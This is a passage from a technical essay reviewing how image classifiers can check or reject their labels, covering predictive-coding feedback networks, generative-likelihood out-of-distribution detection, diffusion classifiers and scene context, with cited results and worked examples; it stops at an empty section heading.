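An earlier predictive coding network shows how much a weak baseline can matter. Haiguang Wen and colleagues reported in 2018 that their network's accuracy rose from about 60% without feedback to more than 70% with it. When Choksi and colleagues reran the code, small changes to the training schedule raised the accuracy without feedback to 70%, and adding a normalisation step raised it to an average of 72%, level with the feedback version. The feedback network also performed at chance in its early iterations, so it was not improving a reasonable first guess.

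The two sides of the comparison also use unequal amounts of computation. Fifteen iterations run every stage of the network 15 more times, and each iteration also computes the predictions and the error corrections, so the result takes at least 16 times as much computation as a single pass. A fair comparison would give the competing method the same amount.

### Self-consistency

*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) introduces CNN-F ("CNN with feedback"), a network that comes closer to testing its own label. It describes an image by its features h, its label y, and a set of hidden variables z. The hidden variables record details that a CNN normally throws away, such as which units were active and where in each small area the strongest response occurred.

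A generative model gives the joint probability of all three. Huang and colleagues call h, y and z self-consistent if each is the most probable choice given the other two:

y maximises p(y | h, z)
h maximises p(h | y, z)
z maximises p(z | h, y)

To find such a combination, CNN-F first labels the image as usual. It then runs backwards from its logits and hidden variables to generate the expected features, moves the current features part of the way towards them, and classifies the result. If a feature is 2.0, the generated value is 1.0 and the step size is 0.1, the feature becomes 1.9. Training rewards both correct labels and generated features that match those of the image.

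Huang and colleagues suggested that easy images should satisfy the consistency conditions after the first pass, so that only difficult ones would need feedback. Inconsistency would then trigger feedback regardless of the network's confidence. In their main accuracy tests, however, they trained the network with a fixed number of iterations, one or two depending on the dataset.

Self-consistency is also weaker than it sounds. Leave out z and suppose that there are two possible sets of features, A and B, and two labels, with these joint probabilities:

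| | Lion | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Features A | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Features B | 0.05 | 0.30 |

"Lion" with features A and "library" with features B are both self-consistent, because in each pair the label is the best one for the features and the features are the best ones for the label. The three conditions don't require the pair to be probable in absolute terms, so they share a weakness with softmax, which only compares the available labels. CNN-F also requires the generated features to stay close to those of the actual image. A large mismatch could be a reason to reject the image, but the reported results concern labelling, not rejection.

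The main tests applied adversarial perturbations to two collections of small pictures, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. Both CNN-F and the plain CNN had also trained on perturbed pictures. The table shows results for the version of CNN-F that averages its logits over the iterations. For each network, "strongest attack" means the method that lowered its accuracy most.

| Test pictures | Plain CNN | CNN-F |
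|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, unaltered | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, strongest attack | 77.1% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 79.1% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, strongest attack | 42.3% | 48.7% |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 was substantial but did not hold for every attack. Against one attack aimed at the whole feedback loop, CNN-F was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the plain CNN. Huang and colleagues also showed examples of blurred and noisy pictures that the feedback had restored.

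### Returning the output to the input

Predify sends feedback down one stage at a time. *Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025) instead returns the network's high-level output directly to its input, as extra channels alongside the image. The whole network runs five times in all, adding the result of each pass to a running total, and a final layer predicts the label from that total.

To keep the loop stable, each pass has less weight than the one before. In the basic version the weights are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, which gives the first pass 64% of the total. Later passes can reverse the first pass's result only if they produce considerably larger values.

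Calhas and Oliveira compared a ResNet-18 with and without this loop on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Unlike the Predify networks, these were trained on images with noise. Without noise, the feedback version was 41.8% accurate and the ordinary one 36.3%. At the highest noise level, they were 27.8% and 26.0% accurate.

The feedback network did better in noise because it was better to begin with. Calhas and Oliveira interpret its lead as greater robustness, but noise lowered its accuracy by 14.0 percentage points and the ordinary network's by only 10.3. They attribute the narrowing gap to both networks approaching random guessing, but guessing among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time, far below 26%.

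The advantage on clean images may come from making better use of limited data. With 512 full-sized training images per category, a ResNet-50 reached 64.4% accuracy with feedback and 59.0% without it. With all of ImageNet (about 1,280 images per category), both versions passed 72%.

Calhas and Oliveira used a control to separate the effect of feedback from that of running the network five times. The control kept the same number of passes, parameters and computations but set the returned signal to zero. They tested the networks on medical images and scored each by the area under the curve for telling the diagnoses apart. On five collections of clean images, real feedback beat the control on two, lost on two and tied on one. On retina photographs with eight kinds of corruption, it won on seven. The average scores on the corrupted photographs were 0.683 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 0.688 for the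 control and 0.697 for real feedback, so about two-thirds of a small gain came from the feedback itself. The exception was Gaussian noise, where the ordinary network scored 0.701 and the feedback network 0.691.

### When no label is correct

All of these results concern pictures that have a correct label. If the picture is random noise, the same feedback could strengthen a wrong first guess.

Suppose a classifier for lions and tigers relies on one feature, which averages 1 for lions and −1 for tigers, and the lion logit exceeds the tiger logit by four times the feature's value. A noisy lion and an image of static both have a value of 0.3, which gives "lion" a confidence of 0.77. If feedback then moves the feature halfway to the lion average, it becomes 0.65 and the confidence rises to 0.93. The feedback has corrected the lion's feature but strengthened a mistake about the static, and the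 final confidence is the same for both images.

If the network's best explanation of an image is "lion" but it still cannot predict most of the pixels, the system could refuse to give a label. The remaining prediction error would be evidence partly independent of the label, because it involves early layers that retain details the final features have lost. But noise is hard to predict too, so a threshold on this error might also reject a noisy image of a lion.

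A few experiments have tested this kind of score, all on simple images. Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (*Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, 2024) trained a small network on MNIST digits and then gave it letters, Japanese characters and clothing. Their score was the network's energy, which is essentially the sum of its squared prediction errors. Before the iterations, energy largely tracked confidence. After 100 iterations the two diverged, especially for uncertain images, and energy was better at separating digits from everything else. This is direct evidence that the iterations can add information about familiarity. However, the predictions in this network ran from the image towards the label, so the experiment did not test whether higher layers can predict an unfamiliar image.

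Alipour and SeyyedSalehi (2024), in *Robust Image Classification in the Presence of Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Samples*, measured how much feedback changes an image. Their network reconstructs its input and feeds the reconstruction back in. They trained it so that familiar images would be attractors, stable points that nearby images move towards. For instance, if a network repeatedly replaces a number x with 1 + 0.5(x − 1), then 3 becomes 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, approaching 1. An input of 1.2 also approaches 1 but moves much less. The network rejects an image that differs too much from its reconstruction.

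After training on MNIST digits, this network distinguished them from Fashion-MNIST pictures with 98.8% accuracy and from greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures with 99.3%. Strong adversarial perturbations lowered these figures by less than half a percentage point, so altered digits were still much closer to their reconstructions than clothing was. But digits look nothing like clothing or photographs, so this test was far easier than distinguishing a fur seal from a sea lion would be.

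More recent designs combine predictions in both directions. The network in *Bidirectional predictive coding* (Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz, 2025) adds up the errors of its upward and downward predictions and adjusts its activities to reduce the total. On small datasets, including CIFAR-10, it classified images about as well as networks trained only to classify, and it could also generate or reconstruct images. Oliviers et al. report that the combined energy helps to detect OOD data.

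It is not yet clear whether such networks can handle large photographs. Pinchetti and colleagues trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 to 89.5% accuracy with the best version of predictive coding and 89.4% with backpropagation, the standard method. With the deeper ResNet-18, the best version of predictive coding reached only 70.4%, compared with 93.2% for backpropagation. *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (Kinman and a colleague, 2026) attributes the trouble with deep networks to a correction signal that shrinks exponentially with depth. The paper's design combines predictions in both directions with an earlier method that adjusts the errors directly instead of the activities.

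Predify avoids this training problem because it starts with a network already trained by backpropagation. Its prediction errors could therefore serve as a rejection score for ImageNet classifiers, which could be tested on pictures of fur seals, fooling images and noisy photographs of known objects. No one appears to have published such a test.

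## Checking with a generative model of images

A feedback network has to use the same layers to label an image and check the label. A separate generative model could check the label instead, by estimating how probable the image is. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this in their work on fooling images, because a label should be trusted less when the image is very improbable.

### What the probability of an image adds

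Suppose a generative model provides p(x|y), the probability of image x among images of category y. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the label:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the category is, and p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all categories. This sum is usually called the likelihood of the image, although it is strictly a density, not a probability.

For example, if dog, cat and horse are equally common categories and a photograph has likelihoods of 900, 50 and 50 under them, in some small unit, the probability of dog is 0.90. An image of static might have likelihoods a million times lower (0.0009, 0.00005 and 0.00005), but the probability of dog would still be 0.90. Dividing by p(x) discards this difference, much as softmax discards the absolute size of the logits. A detector could keep p(x) and reject any image for which it is too low.

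### House numbers that looked more familiar than the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this simple check can fail badly. They used Glow, a generative model that can compute an image's likelihood exactly, and trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing. The table shows the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. Lower values mean the image is more likely under the model.

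| Test images | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| House numbers (SVHN) or digits (MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One uniform shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The gap is about 1.1 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values, which makes a typical house number about 2^3,300 times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 image. A likelihood threshold would reject random static but accept house numbers and blank images.

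Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow barely changed the result. But a model trained on house numbers did not have this problem, and gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by how much the pixels vary. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but a smaller variance. If a model treats a pixel value as normally distributed with variance s², the average log-likelihood of images with the same mean and variance v is

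constant − v/(2s²)

Images that vary less therefore get higher likelihoods, whatever they show. Making pictures greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood, as predicted. The full derivation is a rough approximation for a restricted version of Glow, but it also correctly predicts that a model trained on ImageNet will give higher likelihoods to CIFAR pictures and house numbers than to ImageNet pictures.

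### The densest image is not a typical one

Even a perfect model can give its highest likelihood to an image that would almost never occur. Suppose that "familiar" images consist of 3,072 independent pixel values, each normally distributed around mid-grey (0) with a standard deviation of 1. The log-likelihood is

log p(x) = constant − ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The densest image is plain grey, with every value at 0. But a random image from this distribution has a sum of squares close to 3,072, usually within about 160 of it. Almost all the familiar images look like static, at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from plain grey.

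The plain grey image has e^1,536 times the probability density of a typical sample, but sampling would practically never produce anything like it. Images that look like static are so much more numerous that their number outweighs their lower individual density.

### Two repairs

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of familiar data, not just whether it is high. In the grey-image example, such a test could reject any image whose sum of squares is far from 3,072, including plain grey. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several, but not all, of the cases where likelihood alone had failed.

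An image can have a typical likelihood without being typical. For example, if every value is 1 in the left half of a picture and −1 in the right half, the sum of squares is exactly 3,072, so the picture would pass the test even though it looks nothing like static.

The other repair compares two models. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) argues that the background dominates an image's likelihood. Digits score highly under a clothing model because they have so many black pixels, which are easy to predict. The method trains a second model on randomly altered copies of the training images, which keep the general background but lose much of the object. The score is

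S(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the second model. As Salehi and colleagues explain, if background and foreground contribute separately and both models describe the background equally well, the background terms cancel. For a model trained on clothing and tested on digits, this raised AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996.

That result depends on a suitable background model. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) points out that the method has two settings to tune, and replaces the background model with a measure of each image's complexity. *Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting log p₀ increases the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar images only if the background model gives the unfamiliar ones higher likelihoods. That was true of digits and clothing, but it isn't guaranteed for other images.

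### Why a better model may not be a better detector

As *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out, the likelihood ratio and the complexity measure both amount to comparing the familiar distribution with a stand-in for the unfamiliar one. Yucen Li and colleagues, who argued that classifier-based detectors measure the wrong thing, explain why a comparison of this kind is needed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is unfamiliar are proportional to

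p(x|unfamiliar) / p(x|familiar)

A generative model of familiar images supplies only the denominator of the ratio. Describing the images in different units or coordinates changes a density but not the ratio.

They illustrate the problem with single numbers instead of images. Familiar numbers have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers is centred on 0, and its likelihood gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far to the left, say at −1,000, describes the familiar numbers terribly, but its AUROC is 0.92 because it ranks smaller numbers as more familiar, which is the best possible rule here.

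The same conflict appeared in real networks. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a simple generative model of a classifier's features. When Yucen Li and colleagues made this model fit ImageNet less well, it became steadily better at detecting images from other categories. They also trained generative models of various sizes on photographs of faces. The models with the worst fit were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures, but beyond a certain point, improving the fit lowered AUROC.

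Another difficulty is that a model can record distinctions that do not matter for detection. Suppose half of the training photographs show dogs, split evenly among 1,000 breeds, and the other half show cats, split evenly among ten. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate model may score every dog as much less familiar than a cat. Someone who wants to detect other animals needs a coarser description, and has to decide which differences it should include.

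Generative models can still be useful for checking, but a more realistic image generator will not necessarily be a better detector, and a low or high value of p(x) needs to be compared with something.

### Rebuilding a digit under each label

One alternative is to generate the image that a label implies and compare it with the actual image. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, call this analysis by synthesis. Their classifier has a separate generative model for each digit, which turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a picture of that digit. To score the label y, the classifier looks for the code z that gives the best match:

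ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [−‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z)]

G_y(z) is the generated picture, σ controls how much a mismatch counts, and the penalty discourages improbable codes. For each digit, the classifier tries 8,000 random codes and then improves the best one in 50 steps.

If the classifier applied softmax to these scores, it could still be confident about static, because one digit might match slightly less badly than the others. Schott and colleagues prevent this by adding a constant η for every label:

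p(y|x) = [exp(αℓ_y) + η] / Σ_c [exp(αℓ_c) + η]

where α is a scaling factor. Suppose η is 0.01. For a clear 7, the exponential might be 1 for "7" and almost zero for the other nine digits, which gives a confidence of 1.01/1.10, or 0.92. For static, it might be 0.0001 for "7" and 0.000001 for each of the others. Ordinary softmax would again give 0.92, but with η the confidence is 0.10, an even split.

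The analysis-by-synthesis classifier labelled 99.0% of MNIST digits correctly, about the same as an ordinary CNN (99.1%). A search starting from random noise found unrecognisable images that the CNN labelled with at least 90% confidence, but it found no such images for the analysis-by-synthesis classifier. Adding η to the CNN did not help, so the improvement depended on the generative scores.

The classifier also coped well with noise. Salt-and-pepper noise typically had to change about 180 of an image's 784 pixels to cause a mistake, compared with 44 for the CNN. The results for adversarial perturbations depended on the kind of limit placed on the change. When the total change was limited, the classifier's accuracy was 80%, compared with 8% for the CNN and 35% for a network trained to resist perturbations. Its accuracy was only 8% when the limit applied to each pixel, while the specially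 trained network reached 88%. A version of the classifier that first made every pixel black or white reached 77% under the same limit.

The approach did not extend easily to photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 54%. The search also generates at least 80,000 pictures to classify one digit, and the total grows with the number of categories.

### Rebuilding only from the winning label

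In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) use a check that takes much less computation. Their classifier is a capsule network, in which each category has its own group of units, called a capsule. The capsule's activity represents how strongly the image matches the category and details of the object's appearance. A second network learns to rebuild the image from the correct capsule alone.

The system keeps the winning capsule for a new image, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image. It rejects the image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. This system rebuilds the image from the proposed label, unlike the feedback network that rejected images by how much they changed. If an altered 6 activates the capsule for "1", the rebuilt version looks more like a 1, and the system can detect the error by comparing it with the original.

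Frosst and colleagues set the threshold so that the check would reject about 5% of ordinary validation images. The network correctly labelled 99.4% of MNIST digits, 90.4% of clothing pictures and 89.0% of house numbers. They tested detection on adversarial perturbations, not on static or new objects. The check caught many of the altered digits and clothing pictures, and it also worked with ordinary CNNs that had learned to rebuild images. On house numbers, only the capsule version was effective when the perturbations targeted the network directly. Perturbations that also reduce the mismatch between an image and its rebuilt version can pass the check, though they often make the image resemble its new label.

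Pixel-by-pixel error is a poor measure of similarity for more complex images. Suppose part of a zebra has alternating black (0) and white (1) stripes, each one pixel wide. A reconstruction with perfect stripes shifted by one pixel would have a squared error of 1 at every pixel. A plain grey (0.5) patch would have an error of only 0.25, so it would count as the better match. Frosst and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to using their method on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

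Noise causes trouble for the same reason. Even if the model reconstructed the clean digit perfectly, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each pixel would add about 71 to the squared distance over 784 pixels. A threshold chosen on clean images could therefore reject a noisy 7 that the classifier had labelled correctly.

### Classifying an image by removing noise

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, made this kind of check possible for ImageNet photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, usually with a label or caption as a guide. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such models into classifiers without further training. The method has four steps:

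1. Add random noise ε to the image x. At noise level t, the noisy image is x_t = √a_t x + √(1 − a_t) ε, where a_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases.
2. For each label c, ask the model to predict the noise on the assumption that the image shows c.
3. Measure the squared error, ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, c)‖², where ε̂ is the prediction.
4. Repeat with many noise samples and levels, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

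The average error is a proxy for the negative log-likelihood of the image given the label, so the last step follows from Bayes' rule if the categories are equally common.

The classifier should use the same noise for every label, because the error depends much more on the noise than on the label. Suppose a photograph shows a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog. With one noise sample, the errors might be 100 for "Great Pyrenees" and 101 for "Samoyed", and with another, 140 and 141. The correct label has the lower error both times. But if each label had its own noise, the classifier might compare 140 for "Great Pyrenees" with 101 for "Samoyed" and choose the wrong breed.

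The table compares a diffusion classifier with two ordinary networks, all trained only on ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabels, ImageNetV2 is a newer set of ordinary photographs, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 4.7% | 65.5% | 39.1% |
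| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 20.8% | 69.6% | 39.9% |
| Diffusion classifier | 79.1% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 33.9% |

The diffusion classifier was competitive on ordinary photographs and clearly better on ImageNet-A, but it had no such advantage on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. It may have done better on ImageNet-A partly because its mistakes differ from those of the ResNet-50 used to choose that dataset's photographs.

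### Shape, distortion and different mistakes

Diffusion classifiers depend much more on shape than most networks do. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested image generators on the same 17 sets of altered pictures Geirhos's group had used to compare networks with people. The table includes ViT-22B, a very large classifier trained on four billion images. The last column measures how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong on the same picture, scaled so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

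| Model | Chose shape over texture | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (diffusion) | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion (diffusion) | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

The two diffusion models classified images by shape about as often as people do. Learning from noisy images seems to explain part of this, since a ResNet-50 trained with diffusion-style noise classified by shape 57% of the time. But its accuracy on the altered pictures rose only to 57%, so relying more on shape did not by itself make it much more robust.

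Imagen did about as well as people on blurred pictures, on which many ordinary networks do worse. It was much worse than people on pictures that kept only fine detail, and both diffusion models were poor at recognising rotated objects. ViT-22B was the most accurate overall, so accuracy alone does not justify using a diffusion model as a second stage.

A better reason to check with a generative model is that it may not make the same mistakes as the first stage. Jaini and colleagues tested models on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and found that ordinary classifiers made errors similar to one another's, while the generative models' errors were closer to people's.

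Further training can improve accuracy on corrupted pictures, but only slightly so far. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion to cover rarer kinds of images, using captions but no new photographs. Accuracy rose by about 2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures with one version of the model, but fell on two collections of messier photographs, many of which show several objects.

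### Does a generative classifier ignore the background?

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found that generative classifiers can depend less on misleading cues than ordinary networks do. One test used Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. On the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, a diffusion classifier was right 79.4% of the time and an ordinary network 32.2%. On tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data, the figures were 90.8% and 78.3%. Both kinds of classifier were trained from scratch on the same data, and larger ordinary networks did not close the gap on Waterbirds.

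They attribute this to the training task. Once an ordinary network can label most birds from the background, its training penalty is low, so further training teaches it little about the bird. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning about both the bird and the background. But in a simplified example with two categories, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one when the feature that really defined the category varied too much.

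More recent results for text-to-image models suggest the opposite. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that diffusion classifiers lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP on ImageNet-B, a test of reliance on the background. However, they were less likely to attach an attribute to the wrong object.

The two studies used different models and training data, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The way a diffusion classifier adds up errors may also matter. Suppose a cow on a beach fills 10% of a photograph. Compared with "seal", the label "cow" might lower the average error by 0.5 on the animal but raise it by 0.1 on the beach, because the model associates cows with grass. Over the whole photograph, the error for "cow" is higher by 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the classifier chooses "seal". A model that represents the cow well can therefore still choose the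 wrong label because the background covers more of the photograph.

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

Like softmax, a diffusion classifier only compares the available labels, so it assigns one even when none is correct. The absolute size of its denoising error might show that an image is unfamiliar.

Yucen Li and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The model's error in removing noise distinguished iNaturalist's plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. The model could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had not been trained on that collection. Removing noise evidently depends partly on general abilities, such as continuing a stripe or an edge, that also work on unfamiliar images.

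A check could instead compare the model's error with the proposed label to its error without a label. If the label "lion" does not make the noise added to an image of static any easier to predict, the image provides no evidence for a lion. This would still be a weak test for near-OOD images, since the label "sea lion" would probably reduce the error on a photograph of a fur seal.

### The cost of each image

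The full method is very slow. With 1,000 labels and 250 noise samples for each, it runs the diffusion model 250,000 times per image. Alexander Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues reduced the number of runs by dropping unlikely labels early. For a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, they tested every breed with 25 noise samples and then only the best five with another 225, which took 2,050 runs instead of 9,250. Classifying one of these images took 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card, but an ImageNet photograph still took about 1,000 seconds with Stable Diffusion.

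The amount of computation has remained a problem. Li, Kumar and Pathak called it impractically high in 2025, and *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that the method still needs several runs for every label.

The diffusion model would need far fewer runs if it checked only the five most likely labels from an ordinary classifier. That would take 1,250 runs, or about 11 seconds at the speed measured on cats and dogs. Alexander Li and colleagues found that removing clearly wrong labels first would also make the diffusion classifier more accurate. But the shortlist has no option for "none of these" either, so this shortcut helps with correcting a label but not with refusing one.

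## Checking against the surrounding scene

A photograph usually shows more than the object a classifier has to label. Boats tend to be on water and toasters on kitchen counters, and both have a usual size relative to the things around them. A second stage could check a label against these patterns. The main difficulty is that real objects sometimes turn up in unusual places.

### The scene as a prior

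Bayes' rule shows how a scene can change a label:

p(label | object, scene) ∝ p(object | label) × p(label | scene)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how well the object's appearance fits the label. The second, the scene prior, is how common the label is in scenes of this kind. The formula assumes that an object of a given kind looks the same in every scene.

Suppose a blurred photograph shows a pale oval on a desk. Its appearance favours "bar of soap" over "computer mouse" by 3 to 2, so a classifier given only the oval would give soap a probability of 60%. But if computer mice are 50 times as common on desks as bars of soap, the odds become 50 × 2/3, or about 33 to 1, in favour of the mouse. This gives the mouse a probability of 97%, so using the scene has probably corrected a mistake.

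Now suppose the object on the desk really is a bar of soap. The photograph is sharper, and the object's appearance favours soap by 10 to 1. With the same prior of 50 to 1 for a mouse, the combined odds are 50/10, or 5 to 1, for the mouse. The context check therefore replaces a correct label with a wrong one. It would keep "soap" only if the appearance favoured soap by more than 50 to 1.

The same arithmetic limits how well scene context can correct confident mistakes. A confidence of 99.99% corresponds to odds of about 10,000 to 1, so a prior of 50 to 1 against the label would still leave odds of 200 to 1 in its favour. A context check therefore has to discount the classifier's confidence or treat any conflict with the scene as a reason for doubt.

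### How people use context

*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) reports ten experiments on how people use context, with 80 people in each. The experiments used 2,259 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which objects from 80 categories are outlined. Participants saw a box marking where the object would appear, then saw the photograph, usually for 200 ms, and typed one word to name the object.

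Context mattered most for small objects. With everything outside the object's box removed, people named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole photograph made them 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects, but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest.

In photographs of 1,024 by 1,280 pixels, blurring the surroundings with a standard deviation of 8 pixels made no measurable difference, but at 32 pixels the surroundings no longer helped. People did just as well when the researchers cut the photograph into four pieces and shuffled the ones without the object, but accuracy fell when they cut it into 16 or 64. Replacing the surroundings with a texture that had similar low-level statistics gave no benefit, so people seem to need recognisable things near the object, not just suitable colours and patterns.

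Context also works quickly. Accuracy was about the same whether the photograph appeared for 50, 100 or 200 ms. A mask that followed after 50 or 100 ms weakened the benefit of context but did not affect recognition of objects shown without context, which suggests that using context involves recurrent processing. In another experiment, the surroundings appeared first and vanished before the object was shown alone. Seeing them for just 25 ms was enough to help. Context can therefore act as an expectation formed before the object appears, rather than as a check on a label the viewer has already chosen.

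### Two streams, and the cost of a wrong scene

Mengmi Zhang and colleagues also built CATNet, a network with two streams. One receives an enlarged crop of the object and the other the whole photograph. An attention step gives more weight to the useful locations in each stream, and a recurrent module combines the results and predicts a label eight times in a row. They trained CATNet only on unaltered photographs.

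CATNet's accuracy varied across conditions much as people's did, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 in the seven experiments on the amount and content of context. In the experiment on object size, CATNet averaged 48% and people 58%, although people could type any word while CATNet chose among 55 categories. DeepLab, an existing network without this design, reached 52%.

*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives detailed results for the same photographs. It covers CRTNet, a newer two-stream model, and DenseNet, an ordinary network that is given only the object and a few surrounding pixels. In the table, small objects are about 2 degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length, and large ones are about 8 degrees. A matching scene is a different photograph that contained the same kind of object.

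| Viewer and object size | Object alone | Original photograph | Pasted into a matching scene | Pasted into an unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, small | 38.9% | 66.8% | 48.6% | 22.3% |
| CATNet, small | 22.1% | 53.0% | 46.5% | 10.9% |
| CRTNet, small | 56.7% | 78.4% | 81.4% | 41.2% |
| DenseNet, small | 46.4% | 45.4% | 42.3% | 39.7% |
| People, large | 77.4% | 88.7% | 70.7% | 59.0% |
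| CATNet, large | 74.8% | 81.8% | 78.9% | 47.6% |
| CRTNet, large | 83.0% | 92.9% | 87.7% | 66.4% |
| DenseNet, large | 74.9% | 74.9% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

People and both two-stream models did worse with an unrelated scene than with no scene. CATNet lost half its accuracy on small objects, while DenseNet, which had little access to the scene, lost 7 percentage points. Some of the losses come from pasting objects into scenes, since people also did worse on large objects in matching scenes than on the same objects alone.

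Bomatter and colleagues also rendered 15,773 images of a simulated home, which avoided the unnatural edges that pasting creates and let them break one rule at a time. They raised objects 25 centimetres into the air, put them in unlikely places (such as a microwave in a bathroom), or made them two to four times their normal size. Each change made people less accurate, even enlargement, although larger objects are normally easier to recognise. Small objects that were both floating and out of place were much harder to recognise than the same objects with no surroundings.

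CRTNet has a partial defence against misleading scenes. It makes one prediction from the object alone, y_t, and another from the object and its surroundings, y_tc. A small network estimates how reliable the first prediction is, as a number p between 0 and 1, and the final prediction is

y = p × y_t + (1 − p) × y_tc

In the soap example, the object alone gives soap a probability of 0.91, and adding the scene lowers it to 0.17. If p is 0.9, the final probability is 0.84 and the label correctly stays soap. If p is 0.3, the final probability falls to 0.39 and the label changes to mouse. This rule preserves correct labels for unusual objects that are easy to see, but it also preserves confident mistakes, which are the errors a second stage is most needed to catch.

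### Ordinary networks already use the background

A standard classifier has no separate stream for context, but it still learns from the background because it is trained on whole photographs. Zhang and colleagues show that three well-known ImageNet networks labelled a backpack in an unfamiliar setting as mashed potato, with confidence between 55% and 68%. One of the networks labelled a chair as a guillotine with 74% confidence.

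Object detectors, which find and label every object in a picture, have similar trouble. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A strong detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book it had found before, and relabel a chair as a couch.

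Pasting an object into a photograph noticeably changed the detections of the original objects at 20.6% of positions, on average across 29 photographs. Even when the pasted object covered none of them, it changed them at 4.5% of positions. Context is one possible cause, but Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggest the sharp edges of pasted objects and the way detectors discard overlapping boxes. They saw similar effects when they copied an object within the same photograph, where the combination of objects was not unusual.

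In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much backgrounds influence image classifiers. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained only on backgrounds labelled about 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

They then pasted objects onto new backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was right 82.3% of the time when the background came from a picture of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. For a ResNet-50 trained on only the nine classes, the figures were 89.9% and 75.6%. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made a network choose the background's class instead of the object's.

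But backgrounds also help. About 35% of the photographs got the right label originally but the wrong one with the object on a random background. Training on random backgrounds made a network 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images, but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

### The problem in newer models

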